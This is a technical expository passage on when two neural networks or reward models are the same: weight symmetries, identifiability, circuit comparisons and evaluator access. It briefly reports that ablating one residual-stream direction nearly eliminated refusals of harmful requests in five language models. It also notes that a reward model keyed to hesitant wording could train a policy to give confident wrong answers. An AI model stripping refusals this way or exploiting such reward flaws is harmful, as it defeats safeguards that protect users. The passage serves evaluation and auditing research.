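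If the weight files of two policies or two reward models have matching hashes, the weights match, so both networks compute the same function when the same program runs them in the same way. But much of what affects a model's behaviour is usually outside the weight file. Companies may differ in whether they put hidden instructions before every prompt. Sampling settings also matter, since lowering the temperature makes the most likely tokens even more likely. Two services that run the same reward model can get different scores if they format the prompt and answer differently.

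Rounding can also cause differences. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different chips can add the same numbers in different orders. When two tokens are almost tied, an error of this size can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may be different.

### Swapping and rescaling units

A hidden unit multiplies each of its inputs by an incoming weight, adds a number called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. The next layer multiplies the result by an outgoing weight. One common activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers alone. Here is a network with one input and two hidden ReLU units:

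$$f(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1) + 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x + 4).$$

The table lists each unit's incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight, in that order, for this network and two altered versions.

| Version | First unit | Second unit | Output at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, −1, 3 | −1, 4, 5 | 3 × 3 + 5 × 2 = 19 |
| Units swapped | −1, 4, 5 | 2, −1, 3 | 5 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 19 |
| First unit rescaled by 10 | 20, −10, 0.3 | −1, 4, 5 | 0.3 × 30 + 5 × 2 = 19 |

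The three versions agree for every x. Swapping the units only changes the order of the addition, and rescaling is harmless because ReLU(10z) = 10 ReLU(z). Any positive factor would work, including a million, so two networks can have the same function and weights that are as far apart as we like. (On a computer, dividing by 10 can add a small rounding error. A factor of 8 avoids this, because computers store numbers in binary.)

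The activation function determines which weight changes preserve a network's output, as Shen (2023) sets out in *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence*. We can swap units in a layer whenever they share an activation function. Rescaling works for ReLU but not for tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. But because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), we can change the sign of a tanh unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight together.

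A layer of n tanh units therefore has n! possible orders and 2ⁿ choices of sign, so there are n! × 2ⁿ copies of the same network. For n = 10, that is 3,628,800 × 1,024 = 3,715,891,200 copies. Nearly all of them would have different hashes if saved as files. A network with two such layers has about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ copies.

A language model's last step converts a score for each token into probabilities that depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change the policy. Adding 5 to a reward model's output bias changes its scores but not the preferences it predicts. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) distinguishes changes that preserve a network's function from changes that preserve only its training loss. The shift preserves the language model's function, but it preserves only the training loss of the reward model.

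### Rotations in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, allow a larger family of changes. An attention head in a transformer computes a query vector for one token and a key vector for another, and the dot product of the two affects how much information the first token takes from the second. If the query is (1, 2) and the key is (3, 1), the dot product is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. Rotating both vectors by 90 degrees gives (−2, 1) and (−1, 3), and their dot product is also 5. Applying the same rotation to the query and key weights therefore leaves every attention score unchanged.

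The information that a head passes on goes through a value matrix and then an output matrix. For any invertible matrix M,

$$W_V W_O = (W_V M)(M^{-1} W_O),$$

so whatever M does to the first matrix, its inverse undoes in the second. As Zhao and colleagues note, any invertible matrix will do for the query and key weights as well, and the heads in a layer can also swap places. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026) counts d(d − 1)/2 independent directions of rotation for a head with d dimensions, once for the queries and keys and once for the values and outputs. With 128 dimensions, each count is 8,128.

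Many language models have fewer query–key rotations than this because they use rotary position embeddings, which encode a token's position by turning pairs of coordinates in its query and key. According to *GaugeQuant* (2026), a rotation then leaves the scores unchanged only if it turns each pair within its own plane. This restriction reduces the 8,128 directions to 64 angles but doesn't affect the values and outputs.

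The layers of a transformer all add to one shared vector for each token, called the residual stream. *ARO* (2026) describes how to apply a rotation across the whole network, to every matrix that reads from or writes to this vector, without also changing the model's function. This works for models that use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, because a rotation doesn't change that value.

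### When the function determines the weights

Suppose two networks each have one hidden layer of tanh units, and neither could compute its function with fewer units. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that they compute the same function if and only if swaps and sign flips turn one into the other. Farrugia-Roberts (2023) restates the theorem in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*.

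Complex numbers help to show why the function reveals the weights. Suppose a network has one input and computes

$$f(x) = d + \sum_j a_j \tanh(b_j x + c_j).$$

If x can be a complex number, tanh goes to infinity at evenly spaced points called poles. The poles of unit j are π/|b_j| apart, so their spacing gives the size of the incoming weight b_j. Their position gives c_j/b_j, and how strongly the function grows near them gives a_j/b_j. Together these determine a_j, b_j and c_j, except that reversing all three signs leaves the function unchanged. A full proof also has to deal with units whose poles overlap.

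Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, extended this approach to tanh networks with any number of layers. Their theorem requires, among other things, that no weight is zero and that the biases in a layer have different absolute values. Almost all choices of weights meet the conditions, and when they do, the function determines even the number of layers.

Two of these networks behave identically if and only if they have the same structure, ignoring swaps and sign flips. The parity networks whose circuits had different sizes don't contradict this, because the theorem requires every output to match exactly, and those networks matched only in which answers were right.

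Networks whose outputs match only approximately can have very different weights, even after the best possible alignment. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, cite a proof that the outputs of some sequences of networks converge uniformly to 0 while every set of weights that could produce those outputs grows without limit. A network whose weights are all 0 always outputs 0, so networks late in such a sequence have almost the same outputs as that network but very different weights.

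#### ReLU networks

The graph of a ReLU network is made of straight pieces. In the example above, it bends at x = 0.5, where the first unit switches on and raises the slope by 2 × 3 = 6. The rescaled unit also switches on at 10/20 = 0.5 and raises the slope by 20 × 0.3 = 6, so the scale cannot be recovered from the graph.

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues use bends like these to identify the weights of deep ReLU networks, up to swapping neurons and positive rescaling. Under their condition, two networks that agree on a suitable part of the input space agree everywhere. That is a much stronger conclusion than an evaluator could draw from agreement on a sample, but the evaluator would have to show that the condition holds and that the networks agree exactly throughout that part.

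Other ReLU networks have hidden symmetries, which are changes that preserve the function but aren't combinations of swaps and rescalings. Suppose a unit in the second hidden layer has incoming weights of −2 and −3 and a bias of −1. Its inputs come from ReLU units, so they are never negative. Its weighted sum plus bias is therefore at most −1, and the unit always outputs 0. A developer could change its outgoing weight from 4 to 700, or its first incoming weight from −2 to −2.5, without changing the network's output.

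*Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) proves that if every layer is at least as wide as the input, a positive share of weight settings has no hidden symmetries. In experiments on randomly initialised networks, the estimated probability of having none fell towards 0 as depth increased and rose towards 1 as the input and layers widened together. These results may not carry over to trained networks, whose weights aren't random.

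### Networks with units to spare

A network is reducible if fewer units could compute the same function. For one hidden layer of tanh units, Farrugia-Roberts lists four ways this can happen:

- a unit has an outgoing weight of 0, so it has no effect;
- a unit has incoming weights of 0, so its output is constant and the output bias could replace it;
- two units have the same incoming weights and bias;
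- two units have exactly opposite incoming weights and biases.

A reducible network has infinitely many copies instead of n! × 2ⁿ. For example, if two units have the same incoming weights and bias, and their outgoing weights are 3 and 4, only the sum of 7 affects the network's output. Outgoing weights of 1 and 6, or 1,000 and −993, would give the same output.

The copies of an irreducible tanh network are separate points in the space of all weights. Farrugia-Roberts proves that the copies of a reducible one are connected, so we can move from any copy to any other along straight segments without changing the function. If the function needs at most half of the available units, seven segments are enough.

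A network with randomly chosen weights would almost never be exactly reducible. But Farrugia-Roberts suggests that training may favour reducible networks because they are simple. If so, structural comparisons of trained networks would have to allow for spare units. He also acknowledges that networks with one hidden layer of tanh units aren't directly relevant to modern deep learning.

### Comparing weights up to symmetry

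To avoid counting symmetric copies as different networks, one can put both into a canonical form before comparing them, as the EPIC distance does with reward functions. Farrugia-Roberts gives an algorithm for networks with one hidden layer of tanh units. It merges or removes redundant units, flips signs to make the remaining incoming weights positive, and sorts the units by incoming weight. The table shows this algorithm applied to two networks with the same output bias, again listing each unit's incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight.

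| | First unit | Second unit | Third unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | −3, 1, 2 | 1, 0.5, 4 | 1, 0.5, 1 |
| Network B | 1, 0.5, 7 | 3, −1, −2 | −1, −0.5, 2 |
| Canonical form of both | 3, −1, −2 | 1, 0.5, 5 | 0, 0, 0 |

In network A, the last two units are duplicates, so their outgoing weights add up to 5. In network B, the first and last units are opposites, so their outgoing weights combine to 7 − 2 = 5. The original files have different hashes, but files of the canonical forms would have the same hash unless rounding made the weights differ.

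For attention heads, comparing products of matrices can be enough. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) notes that the product of the value and output matrices stays the same when one is multiplied by an invertible matrix M and the other by its inverse, so comparing the products ignores differences that come only from the choice of M.

Canonical forms are less useful when weights are only similar, because a tiny difference can change how the units are sorted. For separately trained networks, researchers usually align the units instead. They run both networks on the same inputs, measure how strongly each unit in one correlates with each unit in the other, and choose the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation.

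The swap matters when we average the weights of two networks. If we average the original ReLU network and its swapped copy without aligning them, both units get an incoming weight of 0.5, a bias of 1.5 and an outgoing weight of 4. At x = −10, the original and the copy both output 70, but the averaged network outputs 0. If we undo the swap first, the averaged network is identical to the original.

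*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a preprint on small transformers, proposes that models trained with different random seeds have matching activations up to a rotation of the residual stream. However, it reports that their weights still don't match after a search over reorderings, rotations and rescalings. The hypothesis needs testing on larger models.

### Approximate copies without exact symmetry

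A designer can remove the exact symmetries by fixing some weights in advance, in different places for different units. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) examined whether this gives each unit its own role. They trained pairs of networks to classify handwritten digits or small photographs, then tested mixtures of each pair's weights.

When the fixed weights were all zero, swapping units no longer preserved the function exactly, but mixing the networks without alignment still worked badly. Alignment helped about as much as it did for ordinary networks. The units remained nearly interchangeable because the inputs were redundant, so a unit with no connection to one pixel could often get the same information from neighbouring pixels.

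Larger fixed weights did more to keep each unit in the same role, because a unit then needed much larger trainable weights to take over another's function. The effect also depends on the data. Suppose the inputs to a layer of m units really vary in only k independent directions. For randomly chosen fixed weights, Bürgin and colleagues prove that the smallest difference between the fixed parts of any two units, as far as the data can reveal it, is with high probability at least of the order of

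$$\sqrt{k}\; m^{-2/k}.$$

With 64 units, this expression is about 0.02 for k = 2, 1 for k = 8 and 4.4 for k = 32. They trained networks of this size on artificial data and found that mixing two equally without alignment lowered accuracy by 46.4 percentage points for k = 2, 15.7 for k = 8 and 6.1 for k = 32. They tested only two pairs for each k, but the pattern fits the theory.

Like agreement on sampled tests, the match between these approximate copies may not extend to other kinds of data, whereas an exact symmetry keeps the outputs the same for every input.

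### What hashes tell an evaluator

A matching hash is strong evidence that two weight files are the same. If the prompts, settings and software also match, test results for one copy should hold for the other, apart from rounding differences. The evaluator also needs to know that the system in use runs the file with that hash, which a customer of an online service usually can't check.

A different hash is almost no evidence of different behaviour. Swapping two units, editing a comment stored in the file, and retraining the model from scratch all change the hash, and the size of that change doesn't indicate how much the model changed. But a different hash does prove that the files differ, so if a company claims to be running the exact file that an evaluator tested, a different hash refutes the claim, and the evaluator should find out what changed.

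The next step is to look for an exact symmetry that turns one set of weights into the other. If there is one, results about outputs carry over unchanged, and results about internal parts carry over once the symmetry is applied to them. For instance, a finding about the third unit may now apply to the eighth, and after a rotation, a finding about a single coordinate may apply only to a combination of coordinates. If the search fails, the networks may still compute the same function through a hidden symmetry or a different algorithm, so the evaluator has to go back to comparing outputs.

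For a reward model, the search should also cover changes that preserve preferences without preserving scores, such as a shift in the output bias.

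## Can two networks behave alike and compute differently?

Two networks with different weights may work the same way, as when one is a reordered copy of the other, or they may reach the same answers by different procedures, as the loop and formula programs do. Nobody writes down the procedure a trained network follows, so researchers must work it out from the network itself. The clearest results come from small networks that do simple sums.

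### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do it with 59 numbers instead of 12. Many of the networks learned to represent the numbers as points around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. Two different procedures can add numbers represented this way.

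The Clock procedure, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, adds angles. If 12 is at 0° and each hour is 30°, then 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The total is 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock. Because a network stores coordinates rather than angles, it has to use an identity from trigonometry:

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

For 10 and 3, this gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866, which is the cosine of 30°. The network has to multiply numbers from different inputs, which attention can do.

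The Pizza procedure uses only averaging to find the midpoint between the two points, which lies inside the circle. The midpoint's direction from the centre is either at half the answer's angle or exactly opposite, so doubling the midpoint's angle gives the answer in both cases.

| Sum | Direction of midpoint | Doubled | Answer | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 1 | 15° | 30° | 1 | 0.97 |
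| 10 + 3 | 15° | 30° | 1 | 0.26 |
| 4 + 9 | 195° | 390° = 30° | 1 | 0.26 |
| 10 + 4 | none | none | unclear | 0 |

A network can approximately double an angle t using absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and a pair of ReLU units can compute an absolute value. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling step by running that part of the network on all 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible pairs of numbers and checking the outputs. Their account of the network's internal procedure therefore rests partly on a behavioural test of one component.

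The last row of the table shows the weakness of the Pizza procedure. When two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The networks compensate by using several circles that space the numbers differently, so a pair nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another.

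#### Telling the procedures apart

Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one whose attention they held constant, so that its attention could only average. Both got every sum right. The two procedures predict different scores for a candidate answer c:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),$$

where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. A Pizza network should therefore give the right answer a much higher score for 12 + 1 than for 10 + 3, while a Clock network should give it the same score for both.

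To measure this, they took the typical spread of the right answer's score among pairs with the same difference, a − b, and divided it by the score's spread among all pairs. A low ratio means the score depends mostly on the difference, as in the Pizza procedure. The ratio was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the standard one.

They also measured how the scores respond to small changes in each input's representation. Averaging treats the two inputs alike, so the same change to either should have the same effect. With multiplication, the effect of changing one input depends on the other. The average similarity between the two effects was 99% in the network with constant attention and 33% in the standard network.

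Finally, they removed some of the circles. With only one circle left, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at certain differences between the two numbers, as the Pizza procedure predicts. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, while the standard network got 100%.

The two networks always choose the same answer, but their scores differ, so their behaviour is not strictly identical. An evaluator who sees only the answers can't tell them apart, but one who sees the scores can do the first test without looking inside the networks.

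Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with different mixtures of constant and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the networks switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock by these measures. But only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, so there are other ways to solve the problem.

### One algorithm after all?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that Clock and Pizza networks use different algorithms. They examined the layer of units after attention in trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. For each group of units tied to the same circle, they plotted the activity that every pair of numbers produces.

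In the standard network, the pairs of numbers filled a disc, in nearly the same pattern as in the network with constant attention. If attention had already added the angles, all pairs with the same sum would have landed on the same point of a circle. In both networks, the units were most active when the two numbers were close together, which was supposed to be a sign of the Pizza procedure.

The explanation is that the input to each of these units is approximately

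$$\cos(wa + \phi) + \cos(wb + \phi'),$$

where φ and φ′ are angles that the unit has learned. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that if φ = φ′ in every unit, the group's activity depends only on the midpoint of the two points, as in the Pizza procedure. If the two angles are independent, the activity preserves both points, and the pairs form a torus (the surface of a doughnut). Neither case produces the circle that the Clock procedure needs. Across hundreds of trained networks, the two angles were usually close to equal under both kinds of attention. They conclude that the pure Clock procedure is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

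*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), by some of the same researchers, describes both networks at a more abstract level. A number from 1 to 12 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and by 4 must be 1. This is an example of the Chinese remainder theorem. The networks do something similar but less exact. Each group of units raises the scores of a set of evenly spaced answers, such as roughly every fourth number, and the network outputs the answer whose score all the groups raise.

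The differences Zhong and colleagues measured are still real, because they are facts about the same files, but they now look more like differences in how two networks carry out one general method. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues put the torus and the disc in one family, because flattening the torus in a certain way gives the disc. Predicting which sums will fail when a circle is removed requires a finer description than membership in that family.

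### Circuits in language models

Researchers seldom understand a language model's algorithm this well, but they can still count the parts that a task depends on. They did this with the 30 parity networks, whose circuits had two to four units. *Same behavior, different mechanism* applies the same method to GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and to five models with the same architecture that another project trained from different random seeds.

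The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". A second prompt repeated the other name, so its answer was "John". The researchers ran the model on the first prompt but replaced the outputs of some attention heads at the last word with their outputs on the second prompt. They counted a set of heads as sufficient if the model then preferred the second prompt's answer more than 90% of the time.

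All six models were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate. GPT-2 small, which differed from the others in more than its seed, needed a circuit of three heads. The other five differed only in seed, and each needed two heads at this threshold. When the researchers raised the threshold to 95%, some of these five needed two heads and others three. In one model, the number went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed above 97%.

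These changes may be smaller than they sound. If a pair's success rate falls from 95.1% to 94.9%, the circuit size rises from two to three, although the network has barely changed. Evaluators who compare circuits should therefore report the success rates as well as the sizes.

The same pattern appears in somewhat larger models. Three Qwen2.5 models recall countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy. At the 90% threshold, the model with 1.5 billion weights needs exactly two heads, while the models with 0.5 billion and 3 billion weights need exactly three.

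### When an experiment can settle a claim about mechanism

*Same behavior, different mechanism* also gives a condition for when experiments can establish such a claim. Let θ be the true mechanism, and let H be the set of mechanisms that would make the claim false. Each possible experiment a, such as running a prompt or replacing a head's output, has some distribution of results under each mechanism. The information distance is

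$$D^*(\theta) = \max_w \inf_{\theta' \in H} \sum_a w_a\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P^a_\theta \,\|\, P^a_{\theta'}\big),$$

where w_a is the share of trials that the evaluator spends on experiment a. The formula finds the false alternative that is hardest to distinguish from the truth, and then the mix of experiments that best distinguishes them. An evaluator who accepts a chance α of wrongly asserting the claim, and who wants to be sure of asserting it when it is true, needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average.

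For example, suppose the claim is that a pair of heads succeeds more than 90% of the time, and its true rate is 95%. The nearest false alternative is a rate of exactly 90%, which gives D* = 0.0167. With α = 5%, the evaluator needs at least about 180 trials. If the true rate is 91%, the gap is one-fifth as large, D* falls to 0.00057, and the minimum rises to about 5,200 trials, nearly 30 times as many.

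D* can also be zero. Suppose an evaluator wants to establish that the loop program performs n additions, but can only give it positive whole numbers and read the totals. The claim is false of the formula program, which gives the same total as the loop program for every n, so every term in the sum is 0 whatever inputs the evaluator tries. The paper proves that in such cases no valid test can assert the claim with probability greater than α, however many trials it uses.

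The paper's example compares two systems with noisy units. In one, the units feed back into each other, while in the other they form a one-way chain. If you set the input and read the output two steps later, you get exactly the same distribution from both. But recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials.

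A D* of zero is relative to a particular claim and a particular kind of experiment. Reading the output of those two systems after a different delay might distinguish them. Similarly, output scores can distinguish the Clock formula from the Pizza formula when the answers alone can't, but they can't distinguish the Pizza procedure from another procedure that produces the same scores.

### Many circuits and many readings

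Examining a network's internals may turn up too many explanations of how it works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could test every possible circuit, and they found 85 parts of it that could each compute XOR perfectly without the rest.

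They then tried to read each circuit as a series of logical steps. On average, a circuit had about 536 readings that fitted its activity. For example, suppose a unit's activity equals the number of its two inputs that are 1. The unit computes OR if we count any activity above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we count only activity above 1.5. Both readings can fit when other units already supply everything the output needs.

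Starting from an algorithm and searching for it in the network did not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms for XOR by changing the network's activity and checking whether the output changed as each algorithm predicted. Both passed perfectly, with a total of 159 different ways to match their steps to the network's units.

Larger networks had more explanations, with the median rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number but usually left more than one. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models could be different, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

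These results cast doubt on claims that a network uses only algorithm A, so that another network with algorithm B must be different. They don't undermine the weaker claim that some set of two heads is sufficient, because finding more such sets doesn't make it false. The claim that no single head is sufficient is also unaffected, because the evaluator can test every head.

### Comparing algorithms without naming them

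Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, respond by asking the question at a chosen level of detail. In their terms, an interpretation is an algorithm described at that level, and its implementations are all the networks that fit the description. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. A single network can fit many interpretations, so Sun and Toneva compare families of networks.

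Their test, called congruity, doesn't require anyone to say what the algorithm is. It repeats these steps n times:

1. Make variants of the first network by altering parts that don't affect the task. Do the same for the second network.
2. Record the hidden activity of the variants on the same inputs. Measure how well a linear formula can convert one variant's activity into another's.
3. Check whether two variants of the first network are at least as similar to each other as one of them is to a variant of the second. If so, add 1 to a running total s.
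4. Repeat the check with the networks' roles reversed.

Congruity is 1 − |s/n − 1|, where n is the number of rounds and s is the number of successful checks out of 2n. If both networks use the same algorithm, each check should succeed about half the time, so s will be close to n and congruity close to 1. If variants of the same network are always more similar to each other than to variants of the other network, s is 2n and congruity is 0. With ten rounds and 17 successful checks out of 20, congruity is 1 − |1.7 − 1| = 0.3.

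Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures by hand. Four sort the list and compare it with the numbers 1 to 10 in order, and two look for duplicates. They built a transformer for each procedure and made 100 variants of each transformer. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

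Congruity was high between networks that used the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 among sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures. The score therefore reflected broad similarities as well as exact matches.

Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 models with models from another family, Pythia, on the task about Mary and John. Earlier work had found that models within each family share a circuit, but that the circuits differ between the two families. Average congruity was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. The researchers don't know why a few pairs from different families scored higher than expected.

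The experiment with 600 networks is better evidence than the GPT-2 and Pythia comparison that the test detects algorithms. The two model families also differ in their training, so their hidden activity might be less similar even if they solved this task in the same way. An evaluator could check this by comparing the same models on a task where other evidence suggests they share an algorithm.

Congruity also depends on which alterations the evaluator makes in the first step. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that these set the level of description. Someone who permits only tiny changes is comparing detailed procedures, and someone who permits large ones is comparing rough outlines. Their reply to Méloux and colleagues thus explains how one network can fit many descriptions, but it leaves the evaluator to choose the level that matters. (Whether algorithms have any identity apart from such a choice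 is a separate question.)

### One picture from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output at every point on the pixel grid. Each hidden unit's activity can be plotted on the same grid, which makes it easy to see how the network builds up the picture.

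The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked and letting software vary them. Kumar and colleagues rewrote it as a series of layers without changing its computation. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it in the usual way, with gradient descent, to match the first network's picture at every pixel, and the two pictures look identical.

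In the Picbreeder network, the left and right sides of the skull are symmetric from the early layers onwards, and different units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units show irregular patches, and the symmetry appears only at the output. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because it handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several separate pieces, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other.

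They also varied one weight at a time. Some weights in the Picbreeder network changed the height of the mouth or made the skull wink, but the picture was still recognisably a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight broke the picture's symmetry and distorted it in ways that had no obvious meaning.

Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast when they looked at combinations of units and at changes to many weights at once. This suggests that the trained network is not just a rotated version of the other, with the order still present but spread across many units. They chose the printed examples to show each network at its best, but they published the results for every weight.

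The two networks differ in more than the use of gradient descent. People's choices shaped the Picbreeder network over many generations, and its architecture grew as its weights changed. Kumar and colleagues don't claim that gradient descent must always produce fractured representations, and they expect other methods that aim at one fixed target to produce them too.

### What an internal difference predicts

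The firmest predictions are about what happens when someone alters a network. The skull networks respond differently to changed weights, and the Pizza network fails on particular sums when it loses a circle. In a safety example from *Same behavior, different mechanism*, removing a single direction from the residual stream in five language models cut their refusals of harmful requests from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%. This weakness matters if the company publishes the weights, and counting refusals would not have revealed it.

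There is less evidence about new inputs. The adding networks have only 3,481 possible inputs and get them all right, so there is nothing left to predict about their outputs unless a network is damaged. Training on the skull picture likewise used every pixel.

Kumar and colleagues give an example from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as 9 things in all three trials, but it counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals every time. They infer that it used different procedures for different objects. The answers alone can't establish this, because a single adding procedure could also have produced them if it received a wrong number from an earlier step. Today's models are also far more capable than GPT-3.

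An evaluator can still use an internal difference to choose new inputs to test. Suppose two reward models give the same scores to every answer in a test set, but one responds to errors in reasoning and the other to the hesitant wording that usually comes with them. They will score a confidently worded wrong answer differently, and a policy trained on the second will probably learn to write such answers. If an evaluator finds a part of a reward model that tracks hesitancy, the next step is to write confident wrong answers and see how the model scores them.

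The effects on further training are mostly conjecture. Kumar and colleagues argue that a network with one procedure for addition could improve it everywhere at once, while a network with separate procedures for calculus and physics would have to improve each one separately. They suggest that fractured representations may also limit creativity and generalisation in large models. The skull experiment makes these effects plausible, because changing one weight is a little like a step of training, but it didn't test learning. A more direct test would be to train both skull networks on a new left half, such as one with a wider eye, and see whether the right half changes to match.

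### What access the evaluator needs

An evaluator who sees only final answers can't distinguish two networks that always give the same answers. Output scores are sometimes enough to reject a proposed algorithm, as when they ruled out the Clock formula for the network with constant attention. Assessing congruity requires recording hidden activity and altering parts of the network. Measuring a circuit requires replacing the activity of chosen components. Varying the weights or training the network further requires a copy of the weights, or help from someone who has one.

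Partial recordings can mislead because two mechanisms may differ only in a part that nobody recorded. More data from the recorded parts won't always help. In some of the systems in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, recordings of any length could not distinguish the mechanisms, but setting a single hidden unit directly was enough to do so.

Researchers with full access still need careful statistics. If they try many sets of heads on the same 100 prompts and report any that pass the threshold, some will pass by luck. In the GPT-2 models, this method produced claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Tests that account for the number of sets tried made no such error in 3,600 attempts.

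The number of interventions needed also depends on the claim. To show that a small set of heads is sufficient, the evaluator only has to find one such set and test it. To show that no pair is sufficient, the evaluator has to rule out every pair, which took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions in the larger models. Finding good candidates can take more interventions than testing them. Across the larger models, the search used 6.5 million interventions, while the 220 successful tests of circuit claims used 340,000.

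A company could allow much of this work without handing over its weights. An auditor could choose the prompts and the components to replace, and the company could run the interventions and return the results. The auditor would need a way to check that the company had run them on the right model.

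## Does the same training procedure or written rule give the same object?

Under identity by generating rule, the rule can be a written specification that sets a standard for the outputs, such as reward code or a grading rubric. It can also be a training procedure, which consists of an architecture, a dataset, an objective, an order for the examples and a random seed. A training procedure specifies how to make a policy, but people may not know in advance what the policy will do.

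### What counts as an error

A written rule gives an evaluator grounds for calling an output wrong. Suppose the formula program runs on a 32-bit computer and returns a different number from the loop program for n = 50,000. Comparing the two outputs shows only that the programs compute different functions. But if a manager asked for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n, the right answer is 1,250,025,000, so the formula program's output is wrong. Similarly, 5 is the wrong answer to 68 + 57 if the task was plus, but the right answer if it was quus.

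We can write a written rule as a function φ that gives the set of acceptable outputs for each input. A deterministic policy π makes an error at x when π(x) is not in φ(x). Two policies can follow the rule without error and still behave differently on inputs where it allows more than one output. The rule "reply politely in under 50 words" allows more than one output for nearly every input.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use "contract" to mean an explicit statement of expected behaviour that a test could falsify. A training procedure contains no such statement. If nine runs of a training script produce networks that add correctly and the tenth produces one that doesn't, the tenth network is as much a product of the script as the others. Calling it faulty requires a statement of what the script was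 meant to produce.

### A procedure without its seed

Let A be a training procedure, D its data and s its seed, so that the trained policy is A(D, s). If the description of the procedure leaves s out, it fixes a probability distribution over policies, and each run draws one policy from it. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, therefore separate claims about one trained model from claims about the procedure that made it. If L(s) is the score of the model with seed s, the natural score for the procedure is the average over seeds,

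$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_S\big[L(S)\big].$$

An evaluator who tests one model learns about L(s) for only one seed. How much they learn about θ depends on how much the results differ between seeds.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT, an early Google language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the examples. On new examples similar to the training data, every model scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues also tested the models on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer", which doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

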